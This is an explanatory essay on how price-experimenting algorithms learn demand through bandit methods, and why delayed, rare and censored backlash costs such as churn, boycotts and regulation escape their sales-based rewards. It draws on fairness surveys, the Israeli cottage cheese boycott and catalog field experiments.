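# How Pricing Algorithms Learn, or Fail to Learn, the Cost of Customer Backlash

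## How a pricing algorithm learns and what customer backlash is

*Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) defines algorithmic pricing as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices". Airlines have priced this way for decades, and Airbnb gave its hosts a pricing tool in 2013. Some of these programs only follow fixed rules, such as matching a competitor's price. A price-experimenting algorithm varies prices, records what customers do, and shifts towards the prices that earn most. It receives sales data within seconds, but the firm may not find out that a price has angered customers until months later, if ever. Software that learns demand well may therefore not be able to learn the cost of that anger.

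It is uncertain how many firms use such software in 2026. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026), an Associated Press report from October, cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Simon-Kucher of more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries. Of those surveyed, 28% said they used AI software for "real-time price optimization", and 41% said they used it to gather market intelligence such as competitors' prices. Neither figure measures how many firms run price experiments, since a firm can adjust prices to demand without testing any. Durbin and D'Innocenzio say it is unclear how widely retailers use AI to set prices, and a retail technology executive told them that price changes within the day remain "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise.

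### Learning demand from purchases

Firms experiment with prices because they seldom know what customers would pay. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) randomized the price that ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting firm, showed new business customers, and found that better pricing could raise profit by 55%.

Dai, Lin and Slivkins (2026), in *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing*, set out the standard model. Each customer has a value, the highest price he or she would pay, and buys if the posted price p does not exceed it. The demand curve D(p) gives the probability that a customer buys at price p. Expected revenue per customer is then

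R(p) = p · D(p).

A higher price brings in more per sale but loses some sales. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* illustrates this trade-off with a toy market of six customers, who value the product at $1, $2 and so on up to $6, and a seller whose costs are close to zero. At $6, one customer buys and the seller takes in $6. At $4, three buy, so D(4), the share of customers who buy, is one half. The seller takes in $12, or $2 per customer. A price of $3 also yields $12, while $5 and $2 yield $10 each.

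A seller who knew the six values would charge $3 or $4. The firm in the model sees only whether each customer buys, and a purchase at $3 doesn't show whether the same person would have paid $4. So the firm has to build up an estimate of D(p) by posting prices and counting purchases.

Computer scientists treat learning which price to charge as a bandit problem, in which the seller chooses repeatedly among options and can learn their average rewards only by trying them. (The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines.) Trying an option to learn about it, rather than because it currently looks best, is called exploration. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, credits the economist Michael Rothschild with showing in 1974 that a seller who never explores, and always charges the price that currently looks best, may stay at a poor price forever, because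 sales at that price give no information about the alternatives.

Exploration costs money, since some of the prices on trial are bad ones. The measure of that cost is regret, the reward lost over the whole run compared with always choosing the best option. If p* is the best price and the firm charges p₁ to the first customer, p₂ to the second and so on up to customer T, then

Regret(T) = T · R(p*) − [R(p₁) + R(p₂) + … + R(p_T)].

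In the toy market, R(4) is $2 and R(6) is $1, so each customer offered a price of $6 adds $1 of regret. Dai and colleagues suggest interpreting regret as the amount a firm would pay to know the demand curve in advance.

A good algorithm makes regret grow more slowly than the number of customers, T, so the loss per customer shrinks towards zero. Without assumptions about the demand curve, the best guarantee any algorithm can give is regret of the order of T^(2/3), according to Dai and colleagues. For 10,000 customers, that is roughly 460 customers' worth of revenue, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For well-behaved demand curves the rate improves to √T, which Rawat translates into about 100 customers' worth. Learning demand from scratch therefore costs a few percent of revenue over the first 10,000 customers, and less after that.

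### An optimistic rule for choosing prices

A crude way to explore is to try every price a fixed number of times and then keep the one with the best average reward. Slivkins (2019), in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this method's performance during the trial phase terrible, because unpromising prices get as many trials as promising ones. Rules based on an upper confidence bound do better. They treat each price as if it were as good as the data still allow. The software adds a margin of uncertainty to each price's average reward so far, then charges the price with the highest total. The margin for a price shrinks as it is tried more often.

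Rawat gives a version for pricing that the marketing scholar Kanishka Misra and colleagues published in 2019. Leaving out a step that discards clearly inferior prices, the score is

score(p) = average(p) + p · √(2 ln t / n(p)),

where t is the number of customers so far, n(p) is the number who met price p, and ln is the natural logarithm. The factor p is there because one customer can never bring in more than p.

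Suppose the toy market now has a long stream of customers like those six. After 1,000 customers, the software has offered $4 to 900 of them, earning an average of $2.00 each, and $5 to the other 100, earning an average of $1.67. The scores are $2.50 for the $4 price and $3.53 for the $5 price. The software offers the next customer $5, although $4 has earned more on average, because 100 trials leave a wide margin of uncertainty. If the averages are the same after 10,000 customers, 2,000 of whom were offered $5, the scores are $2.19 for $4 and $2.15 for $5, and the software goes back to $4.

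This works because a price that the software has charged many times cannot be much worse than the best one, as long as every true average lies within its margin. Under that condition, the best price's score is at least as high as its true average. Any price the software chooses has a score at least that high, and its true average is at most two margins below its score. The chosen price therefore falls short of the best by at most twice its margin, and that margin shrinks each time the software charges the price.

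The method also does well on realistic numbers. Rawat reports that in a model Misra and colleagues calibrated to ZipRecruiter, with ten prices from $19 to $399 and 7,870 customers a month, their version earned 98% of what a seller who knew demand fully would have earned. In the first month it earned 43% more than a policy of learning first and fixing the price afterwards. *Online Dynamic Pricing of Complementary Products* (2025) counts bandit methods among the most widely adopted machine-learning techniques for dynamic pricing. Researchers also keep extending the optimistic rule. For example, *Optimal Nonparametric Dynamic Pricing with Censored Demand and Adversarial Inventory* (2026) adapts it to sellers whose stock varies.

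### What counts as a reward

All of this concerns only the money from the sale. In the textbook example by Slivkins, the customer "buys (or not) and leaves forever", and the reward is the price p after a sale and 0 otherwise. The model assumes that the whole reward arrives at once and depends only on the price just charged, so the firm's treatment of earlier customers doesn't change how later ones behave. Rawat notes that a bad price loses revenue today and may also affect the customer relationship, but the formulas leave the relationship out. If a customer pays $6, feels cheated and never comes back, the algorithm still records a reward of $6.

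A full account would be

true reward = money from the sale − backlash cost,

where backlash cost is all that a firm loses because customers or the public judge its pricing unfair, including lost customers, brand damage and intervention by regulators. More data will not repair the omission. The margin of uncertainty shrinks around the average sale, and the software becomes more and more certain of a number that was never the right one.

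### The forms of backlash

Backlash starts when customers feel that a price breaks a fairness norm, an unwritten rule about which prices and price rises are acceptable. In *Dynamic Pricing Can Optimize Profits but Alienate Customers*, an article from the University of Texas at Austin's McCombs business school, the marketing scholar Gizem Yalcin Williams describes a shopper who buys something for her dorm room, sees the price change a few days later, and feels that she overpaid, however good the product is. Such a customer may complain, or she may say nothing and buy elsewhere from then on, which firms call churn.

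Customers' anger sometimes becomes public. Uber was widely criticized in 2012 for raising fares during Hurricane Sandy, and surging concert ticket prices have caused outrage more recently. Politicians can respond before a firm changes any prices. Members of Congress scrutinized the grocery chain Kroger over its plans for algorithmic pricing. In *Your Data, Their Profit*, Owens (2026) testified to a US Senate subcommittee in August 2026 about what AI pricing based on personal data costs consumers. Her think tank, Groundwork Collaborative, had taken part in an investigation, after which the grocery delivery firm Instacart ended its price tests.

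Durbin and D'Innocenzio report that legislators in at least 30 US states considered pricing bills in 2026, and Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have restricted the use of shoppers' personal data in pricing. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy warning firms not to hide this use. California prosecutors sued the retailer Target in 2022, alleging that its app showed lower prices before shoppers entered a store and higher ones once they were inside. Target denied basing prices on a shopper's data or behavior but agreed to pay $5 million and accept a ban on using location technology to raise prices.

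Spann and colleagues argue that fear of customer backlash discourages unfair algorithmic pricing. This is plausible for managers, though the evidence they offer on managers is thin (five interviews with pricing experts and 71 usable survey answers). The claim does not extend to the software, because a manager's fear affects an algorithm only if the manager turns it into a limit on the prices the algorithm may try. To set that limit well, the manager needs some idea of what backlash costs.

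Four features make that cost hard to learn from experiments. It comes late, since a customer may stop buying weeks after the price that offended her, when the test may already be over. Its most expensive form is rare, so a firm can collect months of data that include no scandal. It ranges from a single lost order to a settlement of millions, whereas the margin in the optimistic rule depends on every reward falling within a known range. Its cause is often unclear, because a firm may change thousands of prices in a week and angry customers may not say which one angered them. They may even be angry about something that never happened. Durbin and D'Innocenzio mention social media posts that falsely imply Walmart's electronic shelf labels scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices.

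### A grocery app as running example

In an invented example that combines these features, a grocery app has 200,000 customers who each order once a week, and it earns a margin of $5 per order, or $1 million a week. Its pricing algorithm tries a rule that breaks a fairness norm, such as charging more to people who seem to be in a hurry. The rule adds $0.20 to the margin on each order and drives nobody away immediately. But each week it also has a 1-in-150 chance of causing a scandal that costs $9 million, which averages $60,000 a week.

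| | Per order | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Extra margin, which the software records | +$0.20 | +$40,000 |
| Expected cost of a scandal, which it does not record | −$0.30 | −$60,000 |
| Net effect of the rule | −$0.10 | −$20,000 |

Suppose the app tests the rule on half of its customers for a week, and no scandal occurs. By the formula above, with the margin per order in place of the price, the old policy earns $5.00 per order, give or take $0.08, and the new rule earns $5.20, give or take $0.08. The ranges do not overlap, so one week of sales is enough to show that the rule earns more per order. The software then moves every customer onto the rule, even though an order under it is worth only $4.90 once the risk of scandal is included.

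The following weeks are unlikely to correct the mistake. On average, 149 weeks in 150 show a gain of $40,000, and the chance of a full year without a scandal is about 71%. The first scandal comes after 150 weeks on average, or nearly three years. Over that time the rule brings in about $6 million, and the scandal then costs $9 million.

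## The cost of breaking a fairness norm

The $9 million cost of the scandal in the grocery example is invented, and real figures are scarce. Firms rarely publish what they lose after charging an unfair price, and they never learn what an unfair price they avoided would have cost them. Researchers know much more about which prices people call unfair than about how much those prices cost firms.

### Reference prices and reference profits

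*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys in which residents of Toronto and Vancouver judged the conduct of imaginary firms. In the best-known question, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 people, 82% called this unfair. In another question, a transport mix-up makes lettuce scarce, and a grocer who has paid 30 cents a head more than usual raises his price by 30 cents. Of 101 people, 79% found this acceptable.

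Both stories begin with a shortage and end with a higher price, but the grocer is only passing on a cost, while the hardware store makes $5 more per shovel at its customers' expense. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people think customers are entitled to a reference price, usually the last price they paid or the going rate, and the firm is entitled to its reference profit. The firm may raise prices to protect that profit but not to increase it. If its costs fall, though, it has no clear duty to share the saving. When the cost of making a table fell by $20 and the factory kept its price the same, 53% of respondents accepted this.

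People can judge the same price increase fair or unfair depending on how the firm presents it. Told that a car dealer had begun charging $200 above list price for a scarce model, 71% of respondents objected. Only 42% of another group objected when told that the dealer had withdrawn a $200 discount. The surveys also include a case close to today's personalized pricing, in which a landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house, and so is unlikely to move, and raises the rent by $40 a month. Of those asked, 91% considered this unfair. People base these judgments on costs, list prices and motives, but an algorithm that experiments with prices and records only prices and purchases has no information on any of them.

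Rotemberg (2008) reports in *Behavioral Aspects of Price Setting, and Their Policy Implications* that later studies have confirmed the snow-shovel result, but the reason for it remains in dispute. In his account, someone buying a shovel in a blizzard already regrets not having bought it earlier. A seller who cared about her even slightly would not make that regret worse, so raising the price shows that he is selfish, and people want to punish selfish firms. Rotemberg points out that people who never paid the higher price also get angry. If he is right, a firm's sales data will never capture all of the anger, because some of the angry people were not customers.

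Surveys can't measure how much a seller loses by breaking a fairness norm. Kahneman and colleagues found that 68% of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes farther away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. Saying this in a telephone survey is easier than doing it, so the real share is probably lower. Norms also change over time. Kahneman and colleagues expected some unfair practices to spread slowly until people considered them normal, so answers from two Canadian cities in 1984 and 1985 are weak evidence of how customers would react to a particular price in 2026.

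### Unfairness that reduces sales at once

A field test gives firmer evidence that customers act on such judgments. Anderson and Simester (2008), in *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair*, worked with a mail-order catalog that charged more for larger sizes of women's clothing. Customers who needed large sizes reacted badly to paying more than buyers of small sizes, and further investigation suggested they thought the premium unfair. Overall, the premium lowered gross profit by 6% to 8%.

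An algorithm could have learned this without any concept of fairness. The offended customers bought less from the catalog, so software comparing sales under the two price policies would have dropped the premium. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (2019) bases its theory on this kind of reaction. In its model, customers can't see a firm's costs, so they attribute a higher price partly to higher costs and partly to a higher markup, which they resent. Demand becomes more sensitive to price as the perceived markup grows. If all anger worked this way, the demand curve would already include the cost of unfairness, and a firm that learned the curve wouldn't need to account for fairness separately.

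A learning algorithm detects customers' anger only to the extent that it reduces purchases while the algorithm is testing a price. Any harm beyond that needs a separate term in the algorithm's objective.

### Adding backlash to the pricing problem

Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017), in *Consumers' activism*, adapt such a term from earlier work on firms that face a threat of regulation. In their model the firm chooses the price p that maximizes

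V(p) = (p − c) · Q(p) − m(p),

where c is the cost of making one unit, Q(p) is the number of units sold at price p, and m(p) is the loss the firm expects from public backlash. Purchases that customers refuse on the spot are already in Q(p), so the backlash function m(p) covers only the rest of the backlash cost, including any lawsuits. Hendel and colleagues assume that m(p) rises with the price, and rises faster the higher the price already is.

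Suppose the firm raises its price slightly. It earns the increase on each of the Q(p) units that it still sells. It loses the margin p − c on every sale that the increase drives away, and its expected backlash loss grows at the rate m′(p), the slope of m. At the best price these effects cancel out:

Q(p) + (p − c) · Q′(p) − m′(p) = 0,

where Q′(p), the slope of demand, is negative. Now divide by Q(p), and write η for the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. The condition becomes

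(p − c) / p = (1/η) · [1 − m′(p)/Q(p)].

Without backlash, the bracket equals 1 and the textbook rule applies, so a firm's margin, as a share of its price, should be 1/η. The less customers react to price, the more the firm should charge. Backlash shrinks the bracket and lowers the best price. The ratio m′(p)/Q(p) is the marginal backlash cost. If it is 0.30, the firm expects backlash to cost it 30 cents per unit sold for every dollar it adds to its price.

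An invented example shows how large a mistake a firm can make by leaving out m(p). A shop pays $2 per unit for a product and sells 100 − 10p units a week at a price of p dollars. Customers regard $4 as the normal price, and at higher prices the expected loss from backlash is 5 · (p − 4)² dollars a week.

| Price | Weekly profit from sales | Expected backlash loss | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $120.00 | $0.00 | $120.00 |
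| $5.33 | $155.56 | $8.89 | $146.67 |
| $6.00 | $160.00 | $20.00 | $140.00 |

The best price is $5.33, but an algorithm that experiments with prices will settle on $6. It records only the profit from sales, so it behaves as if m(p) were zero at every price. At $6, the firm's recorded profit is $4.44 a week higher than it would be at $5.33, but the firm is actually $6.67 worse off.

The smooth curve in this example makes the calculus easier, but it may be wrong. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a grocery chain that charges 5% more in a town where it has no competitors, and 76% called this unfair. Answers did not differ significantly when the chain charged 10% or 15% more. The people who object may still get angrier as the price rises. But if the loss depends only on how many people object, m(p) jumps as soon as the price breaks the norm and stays flat afterwards. The shop should then either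 keep to $4 or go straight to $6. A cautious trial at $4.10 would be the worst choice because it would cause the full backlash for a few dollars of profit.

Managers seem to allow for something like m(p). Hendel and colleagues cite a study of the 1979 oil crisis, in which large US oil companies held down the price of home heating oil and diesel more than the price of fuels that the public noticed less. Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues (2004), in *Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment*, followed one large American industrial manufacturer through its yearly price revision. Changing prices cost the company about $1.2 million in 1997, and 73% of that went on explaining the new prices to customers and negotiating with those who resisted. This shows that the company paid a good deal to limit backlash, though the spending is not itself a backlash cost. Zbaracki and colleagues also found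 managers who feared antagonizing customers.

### The cottage cheese boycott

The most detailed attempt to quantify m(p) comes from a case in which people, not software, set the prices. Cottage cheese is a staple food in Israel. Three dairies make it, and high tariffs kept imports out during the period Hendel and colleagues studied. The government lifted its price cap in July 2006, and by May 2011 the average price of a 250-gram tub had risen 43%, to about 7 shekels. Prices of dairy products still under price control rose 10% over the same years. More expensive raw milk explains part of the increase, but the price of cottage cheese did not fall when raw milk became cheaper from late 2008.

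The largest dairy, Tnuva, had reason to think it could charge more. *McKinsey advised Tnuva to raise prices*, a June 2011 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, cites unnamed current and former employees as saying that the private equity firm Apax, which bought Tnuva in 2008, hired the consultants McKinsey to examine the dairy's pricing. According to the report, McKinsey found that demand for Tnuva's cheeses was inelastic, meaning that customers would hardly cut their purchases if prices rose, and that Tnuva could therefore raise prices by at least 15%. An economist who had helped with the study reportedly warned that this could backfire on the company.

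The backlash took about three years to come. At the end of May 2011, newspapers and television began covering food prices, and on June 14 a Facebook event called for a boycott of cottage cheese until the price fell to 5 shekels. Nearly 30,000 people had joined a day later, and more than 105,000 by the end of the month. The average price fell 24% between June 14 and June 16. The big supermarket chains moved first, with special offers. On June 24, Tnuva's chairwoman said on television that the company would not cut its prices unilaterally. Three new Facebook groups then called for a boycott of all Tnuva products. Tnuva lowered its wholesale price, and the other two dairies followed.

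To measure the boycott's effect on demand, Hendel and colleagues used daily prices and sales from 1,127 stores between January 2010 and April 2012. The number of tubs sold fell only slightly in the first week, which looks like a feeble boycott. But a price cut of 24% should have raised sales considerably. They therefore estimated demand from the months before the boycott, predicted what stores would have sold at the new, lower prices, and calculated

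boycott index = 100 · (actual sales / predicted sales − 1).

At first, sales were about 30% below the prediction. The gap was larger in areas where more households had computers and internet connections, and it closed within six to eight weeks.

An algorithm that learned from that first week would have recorded a large price cut with no increase in sales, and wrongly estimated that demand hardly depends on price. Applying the textbook pricing rule to that estimate would have led to a higher price.

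The lost sales were modest, adding up to about one week's sales if the gap shrank steadily from 30% to nothing over six weeks. The lower price lasted far longer. It settled at around 5.50 shekels, and Hendel and colleagues found it still near that level more than six years later. The restraint has since weakened, at least among retailers. In *קוטג' ב-7.90 שקלים* ("Cottage cheese at 7.90 shekels"), Kristal (June 2026) reported that the supermarket chain Carrefour had raised its price for the two smaller dairies' tubs by 16.2%, although those dairies had raised theirs by less than 3%. Tnuva had not raised its price.

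### Inferring the backlash cost from the price cut

The boycott could have lowered prices simply by making customers choosier, in which case no backlash term would be necessary. Customers did become choosier. Before the boycott, a 1% increase in one brand's price raised a rival brand's sales by 0.2% on average, and afterwards by 1.0%. Hendel and colleagues therefore checked how far the change in each brand's own elasticity could explain the new prices. Without backlash, the textbook rule gives a price of c · η/(η − 1). If costs stay the same, the new price divided by the old one is

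p_new / p_old = [η_new / (η_new − 1)] · [(η_old − 1) / η_old].

For brand B, the elasticity rose from 3.63 to 4.71, which implies a price cut of 8%.

| Brand | Elasticity before | Elasticity after | Predicted price cut | Actual price cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.56 | no significant change | 0% | 24% |
| B | 3.63 | 4.71 | 8% | 24% |
| C | 4.30 | 5.07 | about 5% | 24% |

These predictions assume that dairies and supermarkets set the retail price jointly. If each sets its own margin, the predicted cuts for B and C grow to 15.4% and 8.6%, still much smaller than the actual cuts.

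Hendel and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to fear of backlash, and for brand A they calculate how strong that fear must have been. They use agriculture and finance ministry figures to put the cost of a tub at 3.83 shekels. Excluding sales tax, the price fell from 6.03 shekels before the boycott to 4.74 after it, which cut the margin from 36.5% of the price to 19.2%. By the pricing condition, the marginal backlash cost is 1 minus the product of the margin and the elasticity, which is 1.564. This gives 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 before the boycott and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 after it. The maker of brand A therefore priced as if each extra shekel would bring 0.43 shekels of backlash per tub before the boycott and 0.70 afterwards, an increase of 63%.

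By the same figures, an algorithm that learned only from sales would have raised the price further. At the price of June 2011, another 15% increase would have lost brand A about a fifth of its sales but raised its profit by 13%. With the backlash term set to zero, the most profitable price is more than 12 shekels with tax, compared with the 7 shekels that had just set off a boycott. The 12-shekel figure isn't a reliable estimate, because it assumes that elasticity stays constant at prices no shop had tried. But the case for a higher price agrees with the consultants' reported advice, which was a sound reading of the sales data.

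### Weak points of the estimate

Hendel and colleagues did not observe the backlash cost. It is a residual in this calculation, so it includes anything else that held the price below the textbook level. Their production cost figure, which they describe as back-of-the-envelope, comes from the price of raw milk and milk's average share in the cost of dairy products generally. If a tub cost 10% more to make than that figure, the two backlash estimates would be 0.53 and 0.83. The elasticity matters even more. Hendel and colleagues also estimated it by other statistical methods, which gave values of 1.845 and 2.392 for brand A before the boycott. Again holding elasticity constant, the first value changes the backlash estimates to 0.33 and 0.65, and the second changes them to 0.13 and 0.54. The estimate increases in every case, but its level before the boycott is close to guesswork.

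One of the paper's summary figures is also doubtful. Hendel and colleagues say that after the boycott, brand A behaved as if its cost per tub had fallen by 0.47 shekels, or 18%. But 0.47 shekels is only about 12% of the 3.83-shekel cost.

The other two brands are harder to explain. Before the boycott they charged about the same as brand A, although their customers were far more sensitive to price. If their production costs were also the same, the formula gives them a negative backlash cost, as though the public would have rewarded them for charging more. For the backlash cost to be zero, a tub would have to cost about 14% more to make for brand B, and 21% more for brand C, than for brand A. That is possible, but the ministry's figures mostly concern brand A, so they can't confirm it or rule it out. The pricing rule may instead describe this market poorly.

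Motives other than fear could also account for part of the price cut. Supermarkets may have used cheap cottage cheese to attract shoppers while the whole country was talking about it. Hendel and colleagues think this likely for the first few days, but it is a less convincing explanation for prices that stayed low for six years. The dairies may also have worried that the boycott would spread to their other products. That would be a backlash cost in the sense used here, but Hendel and colleagues emphasize the threat of regulation and lawsuits. They didn't have the sales data on other products needed to separate the two effects.

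Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure the losses managers expected, which can differ a good deal from the actual losses. Managers had some reason to fear regulation, since the government brought back price control for white cheese, a close substitute, in 2014. They also feared lawsuits, and consumers filed a class action against Tnuva in July 2011. A district court ordered the company to pay about 16 million shekels, but Gornitzky's *The Supreme Court Sets a Very High Bar for Enforcing the Prohibition* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, reports that Israel's Supreme Court overturned the ruling in March 2023. A firm that waited for the outcome to learn what the claim would cost would have waited almost twelve years and recorded no cost except its legal fees.

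## Customers who leave after the price test has ended

Few backlash costs take twelve years to settle, but many arrive well after the sale that caused them. Computer scientists call such late rewards or costs delayed feedback. Their main result about it is reassuring, but it depends on assumptions that don't hold when customers leave.

### Why delay alone does limited harm

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies software that must keep making choices before the results of earlier ones arrive. In pricing, the software charges a customer a price and receives the result only after serving later customers. Each result has a timestamp that identifies the sale it came from.

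One of their methods wraps an ordinary bandit algorithm in a set of queues, one for each price. When the algorithm wants to try $5, the software first checks the $5 queue. If an old result is waiting there, the algorithm takes it and moves on, and no customer has to face the price. If the queue is empty, the software charges real customers $5 until a result for $5 comes in. The algorithm inside therefore works as if there were no delay. The only waste is the extra customers who meet a poor price while its results are outstanding, which gives

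regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over all prices of Δ(p) · G(p),

where Δ(p) is the amount by which price p falls short of the best price, per customer, and G(p) is the expected peak number of outstanding results for that price. If the delays are independent of one another and have a finite average, G(p) is about as large as the average delay, counted in customers, plus terms that grow very slowly. If no delay exceeds some maximum, G(p) can't exceed it either. Joulani and colleagues prove a similar bound for the optimistic rule, with scores computed from the results that have arrived.

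In the toy market, $4 earns $2.00 per customer and $5 earns $1.67. Suppose the software is choosing between these two prices and every result arrives 1,000 customers late. It may then charge $5 to 1,000 more customers than it would have without the delay, which costs at most about $333. That is about 3 cents per customer over the first 10,000 customers and a thirtieth of a cent over the first million.

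The result that delay only adds to regret requires stable demand. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, delay multiplies regret in the bound that Joulani and colleagues prove. When regret without delay grows like √T, a constant delay of 99 customers makes the bound ten times as large.

Later researchers tightened the result for stable demand. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) replaces the average delay with a quantile, such as the median. If half of all results arrive within a day, it matters little that a few take a year, because the software can learn from the fast half with about twice the regret. This works only if slow results resemble fast ones. If they differ, the results seen so far are biased, but the software can still learn. According to *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026),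 the extra regret in a standard bandit problem in that case grows with the largest average delay of any option.

All these guarantees depend on conditions that clicks on advertisements meet more reliably than angry customers' reactions do. In Joulani and colleagues' version, every result must eventually arrive, labelled with the price that produced it, and the software must keep running until then.

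If a firm assigns prices at random to customer accounts and keeps the records, it can look up which price a customer was shown even if she leaves months later. The records don't help if she has seen dozens of test prices, and they can't link harm such as a public scandal to a particular price. The loss of a customer may also never show up in the data, because most customers who leave don't announce it. And the software often stops learning too soon. A firm that runs a two-week test and then fixes its price has made its decision before most of the departures happen.

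### Losses that look like zeros

Statisticians call data censored when observation stops before the event has had time to happen. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, describe this problem in online advertising, where a click comes within seconds and a purchase may follow days later. In data from the advertising company Criteo, only 35% of purchases came within an hour, and about 13% could be traced to advertisements more than two weeks old. If someone has not yet bought, the data don't show whether she will buy later or never.

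The queues described above don't help when only a purchase generates a report, because every report is then a success and every advertisement appears to work 100% of the time. With churn, the reports are of departures, so if the software learned only from them, every price would appear to drive everyone away. In a price test, the error is usually the opposite. The test counts customers who haven't left by the last day as customers who will stay, so it misses the loss of anyone who leaves later.

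Vernade and colleagues correct for this by counting each trial only in proportion to the chance that its result would have arrived by now. Applied to churn, the estimate is

estimated departure rate = departures so far / sum over exposed customers of F(w),

where w is the time since a customer met the price, and F(w) is the share of eventual departures that happen within that time. If half of the eventual departures should have happened by now, the correction doubles the observed rate.

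The firm has to know F, the timetable on which customers leave. Vernade and colleagues consider this realistic for advertising, where companies have long records of how quickly people buy. A firm testing a new pricing practice that may offend customers has no record of how quickly they leave in response. The model also assumes that the timetable is the same for every option, but customers who leave in anger may go more quickly or more slowly than those who leave because they are moving house.

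### A two-week test in the grocery app

To see how much a test can miss, take the grocery app again, this time without scandals. The app tries out a rush surcharge for two weeks on half of its 200,000 customers, chosen at random. Each of them meets the surcharge on one order, which earns the app an extra $0.40. Of these customers, 1% decide to leave because of it, and they go at an even rate over the next 26 weeks. Each one costs the app $120, the margin on 24 weekly orders. The true result per customer is

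$0.40 − 0.01 · $120 = −$0.80.

Customers encounter the surcharge on average one week before the test ends, and only 1 in 26 of the eventual departures happens before the end of the test. Those departures cost about $0.05 per exposed customer, so the test shows a gain of about $0.35. Even this calculation overstates how much of the loss the test would detect, because it counts the app's full $120 loss as soon as a customer leaves. Software that records only sales would register about one missing order from each lost customer and show a gain of almost exactly $0.40.

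The early departures are also hard to notice, since customers leave for many other reasons. Suppose 20% of them would leave over any 26 weeks anyway. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of customers needed in each group is

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the ordinary departure rate over the period and d is the difference the firm wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. After the full wait, p is 0.20 and d is 0.01, so the app needs 25,600 customers per group. At the end of the test both rates are 26 times smaller, and it needs about 826,000, more than eight times as many as it has.

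| Average time since the surcharge | Loss recorded per customer | Result shown | Customers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week (end of test) | $0.05 | +$0.35 | 825,600 |
| 4 weeks | $0.18 | +$0.22 | 201,600 |
| 8 weeks | $0.37 | +$0.03 | 97,600 |
| 13 weeks | $0.60 | −$0.20 | 57,600 |
| 26 weeks | $1.20 | −$0.80 | 25,600 |

With 100,000 customers in each group, the test could detect after about eight weeks that the surcharge drives people away, though the surcharge would still show a small profit at that point. Showing that the extra departures cost more than the surcharge earns is harder than detecting them. The surcharge breaks even if it drives away 0.33% of customers, so the test must distinguish a 1% loss of customers from a 0.33% loss, rather than from no loss. That takes 57,600 customers per group even after the full wait.

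The correction by Vernade and colleagues removes the bias at the end of the test. If the app is given the correct timetable for departures, under which only 1 in 26 has happened by then, it multiplies the recorded loss by 26 and gets the right answer of −$0.80 on average. But this also multiplies the random variation by 26, so with 100,000 customers per group, the corrected result would fall between about −$2.00 and +$0.40 two times in three, which is too wide a range to base a decision on. A wrong timetable would make the result worse. If it had offended customers leaving within six weeks, the app would multiply the loss by only six, arrive at +$0.28 and keep the surcharge.

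*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) shows how much information an algorithm can lack and still learn which option is better. Han's algorithm fills in every missing result with the best possible value, much as the app counts a silent customer as a loyal one, and lowers its estimate as bad results come in. Its performance guarantee holds if, after some fixed wait, a worse option's unreported losses are clearly smaller than the gap between that option and the best one. The surcharge is worse than the old policy by $0.80 per customer, and its unreported losses fall below $0.80 only after nearly nine weeks. If the app discarded its test records after eight weeks, it would keep rating the surcharge above the old policy no matter how many customers it tested.

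Han also proves that every algorithm fails when certain kinds of results are missing. The proof compares two hypothetical cases in which the same share of results never arrives. The cases differ only in which option's missing results were good, so both produce the same data. An algorithm therefore can't distinguish between them, and in at least one case its regret grows in proportion to the number of customers.

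Even a firm that keeps every record and never stops its software may lose a lot of money while it waits for results. Suppose the app applied the surcharge to all its customers during the wait, each customer faced it once every two weeks, and the risk was the same each time. After 26 weeks, the app would still be waiting for the results of 2.6 million surcharges, each costing it $0.80 on average. The delay would cost about $2.1 million, or two weeks' margin for the whole business. This is called a fixed cost in the theory because it doesn't grow with the number of customers served afterwards.

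One strand of the theory fits churn more closely because it treats the delay itself as the reward. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the time a user spends on a web page, which the site can measure only once the user leaves. The months a subscriber stays with a firm have the same structure. The firm can then identify bad prices early, because offended subscribers leave first. But the extra regret grows with the average stay under the second-best price, so a firm whose subscribers typically stay for two years would still need years to choose between its two best prices. Firms would therefore prefer an earlier sign of churn.

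### Customers who saw the price fall

The churn rate in the grocery example is invented, but a field experiment shows that such late losses can be large. In *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, Anderson and Simester (2010) tested whether managers are right to fear antagonizing customers. They ran a randomized experiment on more than 50,000 customers and measured their purchases over 28 months.

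Time magazine's account of the study describes a retailer that sold software, electronics, clothing, books and other goods. Some customers received a catalog with discounts averaging 62%, and others received one with discounts averaging 34%. Among customers who had previously paid full price, those who received the deeper discounts placed nearly 15% fewer orders than those who received the shallower ones, and 34% of them ordered nothing, compared with 27%.

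These customers were reacting to seeing the same retailer sell a product for less than they had paid for it. The experiment is relevant to algorithms that test prices, because they lower prices as well as raise them, and so keep creating customers who recently paid more than the current price. It is not evidence of how people respond to a price increase or a personalized surcharge.

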